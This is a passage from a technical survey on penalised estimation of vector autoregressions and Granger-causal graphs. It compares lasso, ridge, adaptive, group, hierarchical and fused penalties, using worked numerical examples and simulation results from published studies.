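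Exact duplicates are the extreme case. In the earlier example with two identical regressors, the coefficient pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (102, −100) all fitted perfectly. Their absolute values sum to 2, 2 and 202, so the lasso rules out the third pair, but it penalizes (2, 0), (0, 2) and every split between them equally. The squares for the three original pairs sum to 4, 4 and 20,404, while those for (1, 1) sum to only 2, so ridge divides the weight equally.

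Near-duplicate regressors are more common than exact duplicates. Suppose two standardised regressors have a correlation of 0.95 and covariances with the outcome of 0.50 and 0.47. The last row of the table uses the elastic net, which adds the lasso and ridge penalties.

| Estimate | First regressor | Second regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.08 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
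| Elastic net, both penalties | 0.23 | 0.13 |

If another sample reversed the two covariances, the lasso would move its whole coefficient of 0.42 to the second regressor, while each ridge coefficient would change by only 0.10. The forecasts would hardly differ, because the two regressors nearly always move together. The graph would keep the same edge if the regressors are two lags of the same series, but if they belong to different series, the edge would start from the second regressor's series instead of the first's.

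Basu and Matteson note that the elastic net helps prevent such omissions by including the whole group of correlated regressors, but they find that no penalty is clearly the most accurate at estimating the coefficients. Including the whole group also makes the graph denser. *Regularizing Bayesian Predictive Regressions* (2016) treats the lasso-VAR and the ridge-VAR as the two ends of the elastic net, so the same software can fit both.

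### Bias on strong own lags

With uncorrelated regressors, the lasso shrinks every coefficient it keeps toward zero by λ, regardless of the coefficient's size. The largest coefficients in a VAR are often those on a series' own first lag, and small errors in them matter a lot. Suppose a series depends only on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.95. With λ = 0.08 and a sample large enough that other errors are negligible, the lasso estimate is 0.87. The true half-life of a shock is 13.5 periods, but the estimated model implies 5.0. The one-period-ahead MSFE rises by about 6.6%. The same bias on a coefficient of 0.50 would raise it by less than 1%.

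The shortfall can also lead to false nonzero coefficients. The part of the outcome that the shrunken first lag leaves unexplained has a covariance of 0.076 with the second lag. This is just under the cut-off of 0.08, so a little sampling noise can give the second lag a nonzero coefficient even when it has no effect of its own.

λ controls both how many coefficients the lasso keeps and how much it shrinks them, so lowering λ reduces the bias but also keeps more coefficients that should be zero. Davis, Zang and Zheng (2012), in *Sparse Vector Autoregressive Modeling*, simulated six series with one lag, six nonzero coefficients and 100 observations. When all innovations had the same variance, the lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation kept about 17 coefficients on average. It also shrank the large ones. One series depended only on its own past, with a coefficient of 0.8, and even the better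 of their two lasso versions systematically underestimated it. Their method, which selects coefficients and then re-estimates them without a penalty, kept about six, and its estimate of the 0.8 coefficient was nearly unbiased.

### Adaptive lasso and SCAD

Other remedies change the penalty so that large coefficients shrink less. The adaptive lasso starts from a preliminary estimate $\tilde\beta_j$ and gives each coefficient its own penalty, $\lambda|\beta_j|/|\tilde\beta_j|$, which is lighter when the preliminary estimate is larger. With uncorrelated regressors and least squares as the preliminary estimate, the rule subtracts $\lambda/|b_j|$ instead of $\lambda$. If the preliminary estimate comes from an ordinary lasso, any coefficient that the first lasso set to zero has an infinite weight and stays at zero.

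SCAD, short for smoothly clipped absolute deviation, needs no preliminary estimate. It follows the lasso rule for least squares estimates up to 2λ in absolute value, then steadily reduces the shrinkage, and leaves estimates above 3.7λ unchanged (3.7 is the usual setting). Its penalty is not convex, so with correlated regressors the objective can have several local minima, and an algorithm may stop at one that is not the lowest.

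### Broken adaptive ridge

Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, take a different route to sparsity, through repeated ridge regressions. They start with an ordinary ridge estimate $\tilde\beta$ and then minimise

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t}\Big(y_{i,t}-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\beta_j^2}{\tilde\beta_j^2} .$$

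The new estimate then replaces $\tilde\beta$, and the step repeats. A small coefficient gets a heavy penalty, which shrinks it and makes its next penalty heavier, while a large coefficient gets almost no penalty. Once the estimates settle, $\beta_j^2/\tilde\beta_j^2$ is 1 for every nonzero coefficient, so the penalty approximately counts the nonzero coefficients. *An adaptive Ridge procedure for L0 regularization* (2015) applies the same idea to ordinary regression and credits Yves Grandvalet with showing earlier that a weighted ridge regression can reproduce the lasso. It does so when $\beta_j^2$ is divided by $|\tilde\beta_j|$ instead of $\tilde\beta_j^2$, because $\beta_j^2/|\tilde\beta_j|$ settles at $|\beta_j|$.

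With standardised, uncorrelated regressors, each step replaces $\tilde\beta_j$ with $b_j/(1+\lambda/\tilde\beta_j^2)$. A nonzero value that no longer changes must satisfy $\beta_j^2 - b_j\beta_j + \lambda = 0$. This equation has a real solution only if $|b_j|$ is at least $2\sqrt\lambda$, and the solution that the steps converge to is

$$\hat\beta_j=\frac{b_j+\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\sqrt{b_j^2-4\lambda}}{2} .$$

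If $|b_j|$ is below $2\sqrt\lambda$, the only possible limit is zero. With λ = 0.0016, the cut-off is 0.08, the same as for the lasso above. Starting from the ridge value of −0.032, the third coefficient shrinks to −0.0156, −0.0053, −0.0007 and so on towards zero. It never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of steps, so Cubadda and colleagues apply the limiting rule directly, one coefficient at a time, to get exact zeros.

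The next table compares the methods on the earlier example, with λ chosen for each method so that its cut-off is 0.08.

| Least squares | Lasso | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | Broken adaptive ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.487 | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Broken adaptive ridge shrinks both surviving coefficients only a little, but its estimates jump at the cut-off. A least squares value of 0.079 becomes zero, while 0.081 becomes 0.047. Under the lasso, the same small change in the data moves the estimate from 0 to 0.001.

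Another claimed advantage is that the method inherits some of ridge's tendency to treat correlated regressors alike. Cubadda and colleagues prove that, for an outcome with variance 1, if the method keeps two regressors with correlation ρ, the reciprocals of their coefficients differ by at most $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This protection is weak because the theorem does not guarantee that the method keeps both, and with λ = 0.0016 the bound has no effect until the correlation exceeds about 0.997. In the near-duplicate example, where the correlation is 0.95, the method keeps the first regressor with a coefficient of 0.497 and drops the second, much as the lasso does.

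Their simulations covered 20 to 320 series and 50 to 500 observations. Broken adaptive ridge most often had the smallest coefficient errors and the smallest forecast errors, and most often found the largest share of the true coefficients. SCAD most often recovered the exact set of nonzero coefficients, though no method did so reliably. The lasso most often included every true nonzero coefficient. These comparisons are based on how often each method came first, so they don't show how large the differences were.

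None of the remedies makes the error fall at a faster rate as the sample grows. Basu and Michailidis (2015) argue in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models* that SCAD's error is of the same order as the lasso's, $\sqrt{s\log(kp)/T}$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in one equation. Cubadda and colleagues derive the same rate for broken adaptive ridge when the true coefficients are exactly sparse. Any advantage over the lasso is therefore a constant factor, which can still be large in samples of a few hundred observations.

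### Using the correlation between innovations

So far each equation has had its own regression, which ignores any correlation between the innovations of different series. The likelihood of a VAR with normal innovations takes it into account. For a given innovation covariance matrix Σ, with inverse Ω, the two lasso objectives for the whole system are

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t u_t'u_t+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i,j}|a^{(\ell)}_{ij}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2T}\sum_t u_t'\,\Omega\,u_t+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i,j}|a^{(\ell)}_{ij}| ,$$

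where $u_t$ stands for the errors that the candidate coefficients imply.

Without a penalty, both losses give the same estimate, because each reaches its minimum when the errors of every equation are uncorrelated with every regressor, whatever Ω is. A penalty leaves some correlation, and Ω then affects how the estimate balances it across equations. *Penalized Likelihood Estimation in High-Dimensional Time Series Models and its Application* (2015) also describes this difference between penalised and unpenalised VARs.

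Suppose that the innovations of series 1 and 2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the analyst has correctly set every coefficient in the equation for series 2 to zero. The current value of series 2 is then its innovation, which helps predict the innovation of series 1. Subtracting 0.9 times series 2 from series 1 cuts the noise variance in the equation for series 1 from 1 to 0.19 and the standard errors of its coefficients by more than half.

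Davis and colleagues compared the two losses in their six-series simulation, raising the innovation variance of series 1 from 1 to 100. When the variance was 1, the total squared error of the coefficients was slightly smaller with least squares (0.146) than with the likelihood (0.159). When it was 100, the error was 2.700 with least squares and 0.825 with the likelihood. They attribute the gap to the innovation covariance matrix, but only the variance of series 1 changed, while the correlations stayed the same and never exceeded 0.25. With a single λ for all six equations, the least squares lasso penalised the noisy equation too lightly and selected many false effects on series 1. A separate λ for each equation, which Basu and Matteson suggest when error variances differ, might have removed much of the gap without using the likelihood loss.

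Basu and Michailidis offer a better test of correlation, because all their innovations had variance 1. One of their designs has 30 series, one lag and 120 observations. The series are split into two halves, and innovations within each half have correlation ρ. The table gives the size of the error in $A_1$ divided by the size of $A_1$, so an estimate with every coefficient at zero would score 1.

| Method | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
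|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 2.33 | 2.98 | 4.94 |
| Ridge | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Lasso, least squares loss | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Lasso, likelihood loss, estimated Σ | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Lasso, likelihood loss, true Σ | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With strongly correlated innovations, the ordinary lasso was barely better than setting every coefficient to zero and worse than ridge, even though the true matrix was sparse with strong coefficients. Using the likelihood loss made the lasso better than ridge again and helped to locate the edges. At ρ = 0.9, the probability that a true edge ranked above an absent one was 0.63 with least squares loss and 0.85 with likelihood loss, where guessing would give 0.5.

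Σ has to be estimated, which is difficult because for 168 series it has 14,196 distinct entries and the likelihood depends on its inverse, Ω. Basu and Michailidis estimated Σ from the residuals of an ordinary lasso, while Davis and colleagues alternated between updating Σ and the coefficients. *Identifying Demand Effects in a Large Network of Product Categories* (2015) adds a second lasso penalty on the off-diagonal entries of Ω. This makes the estimate more stable in large systems and gives a sparse undirected graph of the links within a period.

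### The Minnesota prior as ridge

Both penalties have a Bayesian interpretation. If the innovations are normal and each coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable coefficients given the data are a ridge estimate. Replacing the normal prior with a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives a lasso estimate. The ridge estimate is also the posterior mean, but the lasso estimate differs from its posterior mean, which is generally not sparse.

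For a coefficient with prior variance $v$ in an equation with innovation variance $\sigma_i^2$, the equivalent ridge strength is $\sigma_i^2/(Tv)$. A tighter prior means a heavier penalty, and more data a lighter one. Economists rarely give every coefficient the same prior variance. The Minnesota prior, which Litterman developed for his Bayesian VARs, treats distant lags and other series with more suspicion than recent values of the series itself. Ballarin (2024), in *Ridge Regularized Estimation of VAR Models for Inference*, gives a common version of the variances:

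$$v^{(\ell)}_{ii}=\frac{\tau^2}{\ell^2}, \qquad v^{(\ell)}_{ij}=\theta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\ell^2}\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2}\quad (j\neq i) .$$

Here τ sets the overall tightness, and θ, between 0 and 1, lowers the variance for other series. Substituting these into the ridge strength gives

$$\lambda^{(\ell)}_{ii}=\frac{\ell^2\sigma_i^2}{T\tau^2}, \qquad \lambda^{(\ell)}_{ij}=\frac{\ell^2\sigma_j^2}{T\,\theta\,\tau^2}\quad (j\neq i) .$$

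The penalty grows with the square of the lag. The factor $\sigma_j^2$ adjusts for the units of series $j$, much as standardising does.

With 100 observations, τ = 0.2, θ = 0.5 and innovation variances of 1, the penalty strength is 0.25 for a series' own first lag and 4 for its own fourth lag. For another series' first and fourth lags, it is 0.5 and 8. If the regressors were uncorrelated with variance 1, a least squares value of 0.50 would shrink to 0.40 and 0.10 at the series' own first and fourth lags, and to 0.33 and 0.06 at the other series' lags, with none exactly zero.

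The prior can also be centred on values other than zero. For persistent series, the Minnesota prior usually centres the first own lag on 1 and everything else on 0, so that without any data each series would be a random walk. This reduces the bias on strong own lags. With a divisor of 1.25, shrinkage towards zero turns a least squares value of 0.95 into 0.76, while shrinkage towards 1 turns it into 0.96. For a series that is not persistent, shrinkage towards 1 adds bias, moving a least squares value of 0.50 to 0.60.

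The posterior mean formula uses the likelihood loss. Ballarin points out that it therefore differs in general from ridge on the least squares loss. Litterman's version assumes that Σ is diagonal, so the equations separate again.

Unequal weights can also have effects that nobody intended. Consider the single series

$$y_t=y_{t-1}-0.25\,y_{t-2}+u_t ,$$

whose companion matrix has both eigenvalues at 0.5. A very heavy penalty on the second lag, with none on the first, leaves a regression on the first lag alone. Its coefficient is 0.8, the correlation between neighbouring values, so the estimated series is much more persistent than the true one. Ballarin found the same in a simulated system of two series with two lags. Penalising only the first lag made the coefficients on the second grow, and when the two penalties were very unequal, the largest eigenvalue rose above its least squares value.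 An equal penalty on both lags lowered it.

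## Group penalties that select whole edges and lags

The lasso penalises each lag coefficient separately, so one wrongly nonzero coefficient at any lag adds a false edge to the Granger-causal graph. Group penalties treat all the lag coefficients from one series to another as a block and keep or remove them together. Other groupings drop distant lags before recent ones, so the data determine how many lags the model includes.

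### One decision for each pair

Suppose that λ makes the lasso keep a truly zero coefficient 5% of the time, and that the estimation errors at different lags are independent. A pair of series with no true edge then gets a false edge 5% of the time in a one-lag model, 19% of the time with four lags and 46% with twelve. A larger λ would reduce these rates but also remove more true effects.

Lozano, Abe and colleagues (2009), in *Grouped graphical Granger modeling for gene expression regulatory networks discovery*, proposed to select a series' past as a whole instead. *Sparse Causal Discovery in Multivariate Time Series* made the same proposal in the same year. Write $a_{ij}$ for the block $(a^{(1)}_{ij}, \dots, a^{(p)}_{ij})$. The group lasso estimate for series $i$ minimises

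$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t\Big(y_{i,t}-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}a^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,y_{j,t-\ell}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert a_{ij}\rVert , \qquad \lVert a_{ij}\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\big(a^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big)^2} .$$

The group lasso penalty is λ times the sum of the blocks' lengths, where a block's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Without the square root, it would be a ridge penalty and would remove no blocks. With a single lag, each block has one coefficient and its length is that coefficient's absolute value, so the group lasso is the ordinary lasso.

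For standardised, uncorrelated regressors, the shrinkage rule is the lasso rule applied to the length of the block. Let $b_{ij}$ be the block of least squares estimates. The block stays at zero if $\lVert b_{ij}\rVert$ is at most λ. Otherwise its length falls by λ and its direction stays the same:

$$\hat a_{ij}=\max\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\lVert b_{ij}\rVert},\,0\Big)\,b_{ij} .$$

Least squares estimates of 0.3 and 0.4 at two lags form a block of length 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the rule halves that length, which gives 0.15 and 0.20. Estimates of 0.12 and 0.16 form a block of length 0.2, which is less than λ, so both become zero and the edge disappears.

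The group lasso can also find edges that the lasso misses. Four lag coefficients of 0.15 each form a vector of length 0.30, so the group lasso keeps the block at a threshold of 0.25, while the lasso with the same λ removes all four. For a fair comparison, suppose that there are 12 lags with uncorrelated regressors and that λ is set separately for each method so that an absent edge appears 5% of the time. If the true effect is spread evenly over the 12 lags, each coefficient must be about 1.3 standard errors in size for the lasso to find the edge half the time, but only 0.9 for the group lasso. If the effect is at one lag only, grouping is a slight disadvantage, since the coefficient must be about 3.1 standard errors for the group lasso and about 2.8 for the lasso.

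Blocks with more coefficients need larger penalties, because noise alone gives them larger norms. The usual choice is to multiply λ by the square root of the number of coefficients in the block.

### How well grouping recovers edges

*Sparse Causal Discovery in Multivariate Time Series* simulates seven series with five lags and 1,000 observations. Ten randomly chosen pairs have effects, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and all other coefficients are zero. The paper tests the methods on ten data sets in each of three conditions: clean series, series with independent measurement noise of similar strength, and series with noise correlated across series and over time.

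Two of the comparison methods were the lasso and a version of ridge that tests every coefficient against zero, adjusting for the number of tests. These tests replace a cut-off chosen by hand. The last method scored each edge by how much the error variance rises without it. The table gives the probability that a true edge ranks above an absent one.

| Lags in the model | Added noise | Lasso | Group lasso | Ridge with tests | Error-variance score |
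|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 5 | Independent | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| 5 | Correlated | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.896 |
| 10 | None | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| 10 | Independent | 0.948 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| 10 | Correlated | 0.861 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.893 |

Grouping helped most with correlated noise and ten lags, where the group lasso beat the lasso by 0.07, several times the standard errors. With independent noise and the correct five lags, the difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. The group lasso also did no worse when the model had twice as many lags as the process.

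The design favours grouping because a true edge has nonzero coefficients at all five lags, yet ridge with tests did about as well. Each equation had only 35 coefficients and 1,000 observations, so the result is little evidence of whether such tests would do as well with more coefficients than observations.

### What a block hides

If only one lag matters, the group lasso still keeps the whole block. Basu, Shojaie and Michailidis (2012), in *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure*, compared the resulting errors. Suppose that each group has $m$ coefficients, that there are $G$ groups in an equation, and that $g$ of them contain all its nonzero coefficients. For a panel of $n$ independent subjects, the errors of the group lasso and the lasso are of order

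$$\frac{\sqrt{g}\,\big(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{\log G}\big)}{\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{s\log(kp)}{n}} ,$$

where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in the equation. Take 168 series with four lags and an equation with ten true edges. If all four lags of each edge matter, the numerators are 13.5 for the group lasso and 16.1 for the lasso. If only one lag of each edge matters, the lasso's falls to 8.1 and the group lasso's stays at 13.5. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers show only which way the comparison moves.

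Basu and colleagues mainly had other groups in mind, such as genes with related functions or stocks in the same industry, with separate groups at each lag. These groups are easier to get wrong than the lags of a pair, and a wrong one creates false edges as well as false lags. They correct this by setting a coefficient to zero when its share of the group's Euclidean length is below a cut-off, which they choose by cross-validation. For example, with λ = 0.25, the penalty shrinks least squares estimates of 0.60 and 0.05 to 0.35 and 0.03. The second is 8% of the group's length, so a cut-off of 10% removes it.

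The group lasso also shrinks the coefficients on the edges it keeps, and a very sparse graph requires a large λ, which shrinks them more. In *A Sparsity-Controlled Vector Autoregressive Model*, Carrizosa, Olivares-Nadal and Ramírez-Cobo show how much this can increase forecast error, using hourly data on solar radiation and four air pollutants in Azusa, California. They compared the group lasso with a method that directly limits the number of series and lags in each equation, without a shrinkage penalty. When each equation could use the past of only one series, both methods chose the same series, but the group lasso's squared forecast error was 191% above that of least squares, compared with 8% for the other method.

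The same weakness can appear in a dense system. In a simulation with ten series, two lags and 90% of the possible links present, Carrizosa and colleagues found that the group lasso's squared error was 48% higher than that of least squares, even when the group lasso could use every series. Each equation had 500 observations for 20 lag coefficients, so least squares already worked well. With a small enough λ, the group lasso would have matched it, so heavy shrinkage caused the loss rather than the grouping itself.

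### The truncating lasso

Grouping the lags of a pair leaves the number of lags, $p$, for the analyst to choose. As *Neural Granger Causality* (2018) notes, a model with too few lags misses slower effects, and one with too many may overfit. Shojaie and Michailidis (2010), in *Discovering Graphical Granger Causality Using the Truncating Lasso Penalty*, estimate $p$ together with the coefficients. Their penalty for the equation of series $i$ is

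$$\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\Psi_\ell\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|a^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big| ,$$

where $\Psi_1 = 1$. At each later lag, $\Psi_\ell$ is a very large number if the previous matrix $A_{\ell-1}$ has fewer than $\beta k^2/(T-\ell)$ nonzero coefficients, and 1 otherwise. A nearly empty matrix at one lag thus forces the next to zero, and this in turn forces every later one to zero. The last lag that survives is the estimate of $p$. The analyst sets β, the share of true edges that the method may miss. With 20 genes, ten time points and β = 0.1, the cut-off for keeping a third lag is 5.7, so five or fewer nonzero coefficients at the second lag end the model there.

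The objective is not convex because the penalty depends on the estimated coefficients. The algorithm fits one lag at a time, starting with the most recent, and repeats until the estimates converge, possibly to a local minimum.

The method assumes that effects become fewer as the lag grows. A quarterly series with a seasonal pattern may depend on the last quarter and on the same quarter a year earlier, but not on the quarters in between. If most series in the system behave this way, the method removes the real effects at lag four because there are almost none at lag two.

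Shojaie and Michailidis designed the truncating lasso for gene expression data, where researchers often have several short series from repeated experiments instead of a single long one. They simulated 100 genes with 50 edges, two lags and 50 replicates of 10 or 20 time points each. An adaptive version of the truncating lasso recovered the graph better than the lasso and the adaptive lasso. Its advantage grew with the number of time points, because more time points meant more possible lags, and shrank as the number of replicates increased. The printed rule cannot be exactly the one they used, because with their β of 0.1 it would require at least 56 nonzero coefficients at the first lag before allowing a second, and the true graph has only 50 edges.

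They also tried to recover two known gene networks. On data from the bacterium *E. coli* with eight time points, the truncating lasso found a larger share of the known edges than the adaptive lasso, and the group lasso did poorly. The other network has nine genes that control cell division in HeLa cells, a human cancer cell line that Lozano and colleagues had also studied. The data had 47 time points, and the model allowed three lags. The truncating lasso did slightly better than the group lasso, which found all the same true edges but more false ones. An algorithm that searches over possible graphs beat both, but such a search becomes infeasible for large networks.

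The HeLa comparison is weak evidence, partly because it has only nine genes and the reference network was incomplete. Shojaie and Michailidis suspected that some of the edges counted as false were real. *Time-lagged Ordered Lasso for network inference* shows that curators later removed some edges from the reference and added others.

The truncating lasso did estimate how long each effect takes, which the rival methods did not. Of its ten edges, six have a lag of one period and four a lag of two, and none uses the third lag. The gene CCNA2, for example, affects E2F1 after one period and CDC6 after two. Shojaie and Michailidis argue that the group lasso loses both the timing and the sign of each effect because it averages over lags. The group lasso does not select a lag, but the penalty given above uses the length of a block, not its average, and every coefficient in the block keeps its own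 size and sign.

*Time-lagged Ordered Lasso for network inference* uses a milder form of the same assumption, requiring a gene's influence to weaken as the lag grows. The method's accuracy kept improving as the maximum lag increased, so this limit did not need tuning.

### Hierarchical lag penalties

The truncating lasso sets one lag order for the whole system. Nicholson and colleagues let the order differ between equations or between pairs, and keep the objective convex. They use a group lasso with nested groups, in which each group contains one lag and all later ones. For one pair with three lags, the penalty is

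$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert(a^{(1)}_{ij},a^{(2)}_{ij},a^{(3)}_{ij})\big\rVert+\big\lVert(a^{(2)}_{ij},a^{(3)}_{ij})\big\rVert+\big|a^{(3)}_{ij}\big|\Big) .$$

The third lag is in all three groups, and the first lag is in only one. If the penalty sets the group that starts at lag 2 to zero, the coefficient at lag 3 is also zero, so a pair's nonzero coefficients run from the first lag without a gap.

With uncorrelated regressors, the estimate can be calculated by applying the group rule to the smallest group, then to the next larger one, and so on. If the least squares estimates for lags one to three are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.12, and λ = 0.08, the first step shrinks the third coefficient from 0.12 to 0.04. The second and third coefficients are now 0.05 and 0.04. Their length as a group is 0.064, which is below 0.08, so both become zero. The last step, on the largest group, shrinks the first coefficient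 to 0.32. The table compares this result with the other penalties and adds a case with a stronger second lag.

| Least squares, lags 1 to 3 | Lasso | Group lasso | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.32, 0, 0.04 | 0.32, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.32, 0, 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.12 | 0.32, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.34, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.02 |

The lasso leaves a gap in the first case, and the group lasso keeps all three lags in both. The hierarchical penalty shrinks later lags the most, as the Minnesota prior does, but it can also remove them.

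Nicholson and colleagues describe a fitted model by a $k \times k$ table of maximum lags. Its entry $L_{ij}$ is the longest lag at which series $j$ has a nonzero coefficient in the equation for series $i$, or zero if there is none. They propose three variants of the penalty, and with three series and five lags these could give the tables

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\2&2&2\\4&4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}5&4&4\\2&2&2\\3&3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}5&3&4\\5&0&5\\5&5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

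The componentwise variant (left) gives each equation its own maximum lag, which all series in the equation share. The own-other variant (middle) lets a series' own past reach one lag further back than the past of the other series. The elementwise variant (right) gives each pair its own maximum lag and applies the penalty above to every pair.

Only the elementwise variant can select individual edges. The other two normally give a series either incoming edges from every other series or none, so they suit forecasting better than graph estimation. In the elementwise table, an off-diagonal zero means there is no edge. For the running example, the table would have a 1 wherever $A_1$ has a nonzero coefficient and a 0 elsewhere.

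Nested groups work badly when an effect begins only at a long lag. With 12 lags, the coefficient at lag 12 belongs to 12 groups. If the coefficients at all earlier lags are zero, the penalty subtracts λ from it 12 times. At λ = 0.08, any lag-12 coefficient up to 0.96 is then set to zero, whereas the lasso would subtract only 0.08.

### Forecasts when the lag structure is known

Nicholson and colleagues simulated 45 series with 100 observations under three lag structures, running each scenario 500 times. The innovations had variance 0.01.

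Scenario 1 has the componentwise structure, in which all series in an equation share a maximum lag, here between one and five. Scenario 2 has the own-other structure with two lags. A third of its series depend only on their own past, and for the rest, the coefficients on a series' own lags are larger than those on other series' lags. In scenario 3, the maximum lag varies by pair of series and is one for about 82% of pairs and four for the rest.

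The table gives the MSFE when the model had the true maximum lag and, after the slash, when it allowed 12 lags. The lag-weighted lasso's penalty grows with the lag at a rate chosen from the data. The Bayesian VAR uses a version of the Minnesota prior.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Componentwise | 0.0279 / 0.0291 | 0.0160 / 0.0207 | 0.0262 / 0.0265 |
| Own-other | 0.0279 / 0.0293 | 0.0158 / 0.0189 | 0.0262 / 0.0266 |
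| Elementwise | 0.0313 / 0.0322 | 0.0166 / 0.0198 | 0.0223 / 0.0236 |
| Lasso | 0.0328 / 0.0397 | 0.0177 / 0.0249 | 0.0228 / 0.0286 |
| Lag-weighted lasso | 0.0316 / 0.0349 | 0.0191 / 0.0341 | 0.0227 / 0.0253 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.0304 / 0.0321 | 0.0197 / 0.0209 | 0.0291 / 0.0300 |

In each scenario, the variant that matches the true structure gave the best forecasts. Its error in scenario 1 was 15% below the lasso's, but nearly three times the innovation variance. In scenario 3, its error was only about 2% below the lasso's when the model had the true maximum lag.

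Allowing too many lags raised the lasso's error by 21%, 41% and 25% in the three scenarios, but raised the matching variant's error by only 4%, 20% and 6%. The lasso penalises lag 12 no more than lag 1, so each additional lag adds 45 coefficients per equation that can fit noise. Analysts rarely know the true maximum lag, so the results with 12 lags are more relevant.

The wrong variant can also do worse than the lasso. In scenario 3 with the true maximum lag, the componentwise penalty had an error 15% above the lasso's, because it forced all 45 series in an equation to share a lag order that most of them did not have. With 12 lags it was again better than the lasso. The elementwise variant beat the lasso in every column, so it seems the safest of the three if the true structure is unknown. But in all three scenarios the effects start at the first lag, as the penalty assumes. Scenarios 1 and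 3 also have an edge between every pair of series, so they test the choice of lags but not the detection of missing edges. The Bayesian VAR, which removes no coefficients, beat both the lasso and the elementwise variant in scenario 1.

The nested groups' heavy shrinkage of distant lags helped in these simulations. Nicholson and colleagues also tried a form of the penalty that shrinks distant lags less. Its errors were between 6% lower and 5% higher than the original's with the true maximum lag, and 3% to 24% higher with 12 lags.

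Scenario 5 has only ten series. Four of them have a maximum lag of two, three have a maximum lag of five, and three are pure noise. With five lags in the model, the lasso's MSFE was 0.0131, only 5% higher than the componentwise penalty's 0.0125. As the number of lags in the model rose to 50, the lasso's forecasts became much worse, while those of the hierarchical penalties barely changed. Longer series narrowed the gap, but the hierarchical penalties still gave better forecasts with 1,000 observations.

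### Recovering the table of lags

Nicholson and colleagues also checked whether each method found the right maximum lags, with 12 lags in the model. They summed the absolute errors in the table of maximum lags and divided by the same sum for a model with no lags. A score above 1 means the method did worse than assuming that nothing depends on the past.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 5 |
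|---|---|---|---|---|
| Componentwise | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| Own-other | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Elementwise | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Lasso | 2.10 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Least squares, order chosen by BIC | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The lasso did poorly because one stray coefficient at a distant lag counts as a large error. In scenario 2, where no true lag exceeds two, its largest average error in the table was about 11 lags, close to the maximum possible. The componentwise and own-other penalties were accurate when the structure they assume was roughly right, but in scenario 3 they did no better than the lasso.

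BIC has the best score in scenario 3 because, with 45 series and 100 observations, least squares can fit only one lag, and one lag happens to be correct for 82% of the pairs. BIC's MSFE was still more than ten times that of the elementwise penalty.

The elementwise scores, between 0.84 and 0.91, give less reason to trust the individual lags in a fitted model. That variant is the most flexible and forecast well throughout, but its lag tables were only 9% to 16% closer to the truth than a table of zeros.

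## Fused penalties for changing and related systems

The penalties so far apply to a single system whose coefficients stay the same over the sample. But a central bank may change how it responds to inflation, and a hospital may have recordings from many patients whose brains work in similar but not identical ways. A fused penalty suits both cases because it makes coefficients equal across neighbouring periods or across systems.

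### Making coefficients equal

Suppose that a coefficient has least squares estimates $b_1$ and $b_2$ in two periods. With standardised, uncorrelated regressors, the fused estimates minimise

$$\tfrac12(\beta_1-b_1)^2+\tfrac12(\beta_2-b_2)^2+\lambda|\beta_1-\beta_2| .$$

If the two estimates differ by more than 2λ, each moves towards the other by λ. Otherwise both become their average. With λ = 0.04, estimates of 0.50 and 0.42 merge at 0.46, while 0.50 and 0.10 stay apart at 0.46 and 0.14. A penalty on the squared difference also pulls the estimates together but never makes them equal, just as ridge never makes a coefficient exactly zero.

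The fused penalty has its corner where the coefficients are equal, rather than at zero like the lasso penalty, so fusing alone does not remove edges. For example, estimates of 0.05 and −0.01 merge at 0.02, which leaves an edge in both periods. The full fused lasso adds a lasso term, and we can compute it by fusing first and then applying the lasso rule. With a lasso strength of 0.03, the merged 0.02 becomes zero and the merged 0.46 becomes 0.43.

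### Coefficients that jump at unknown dates

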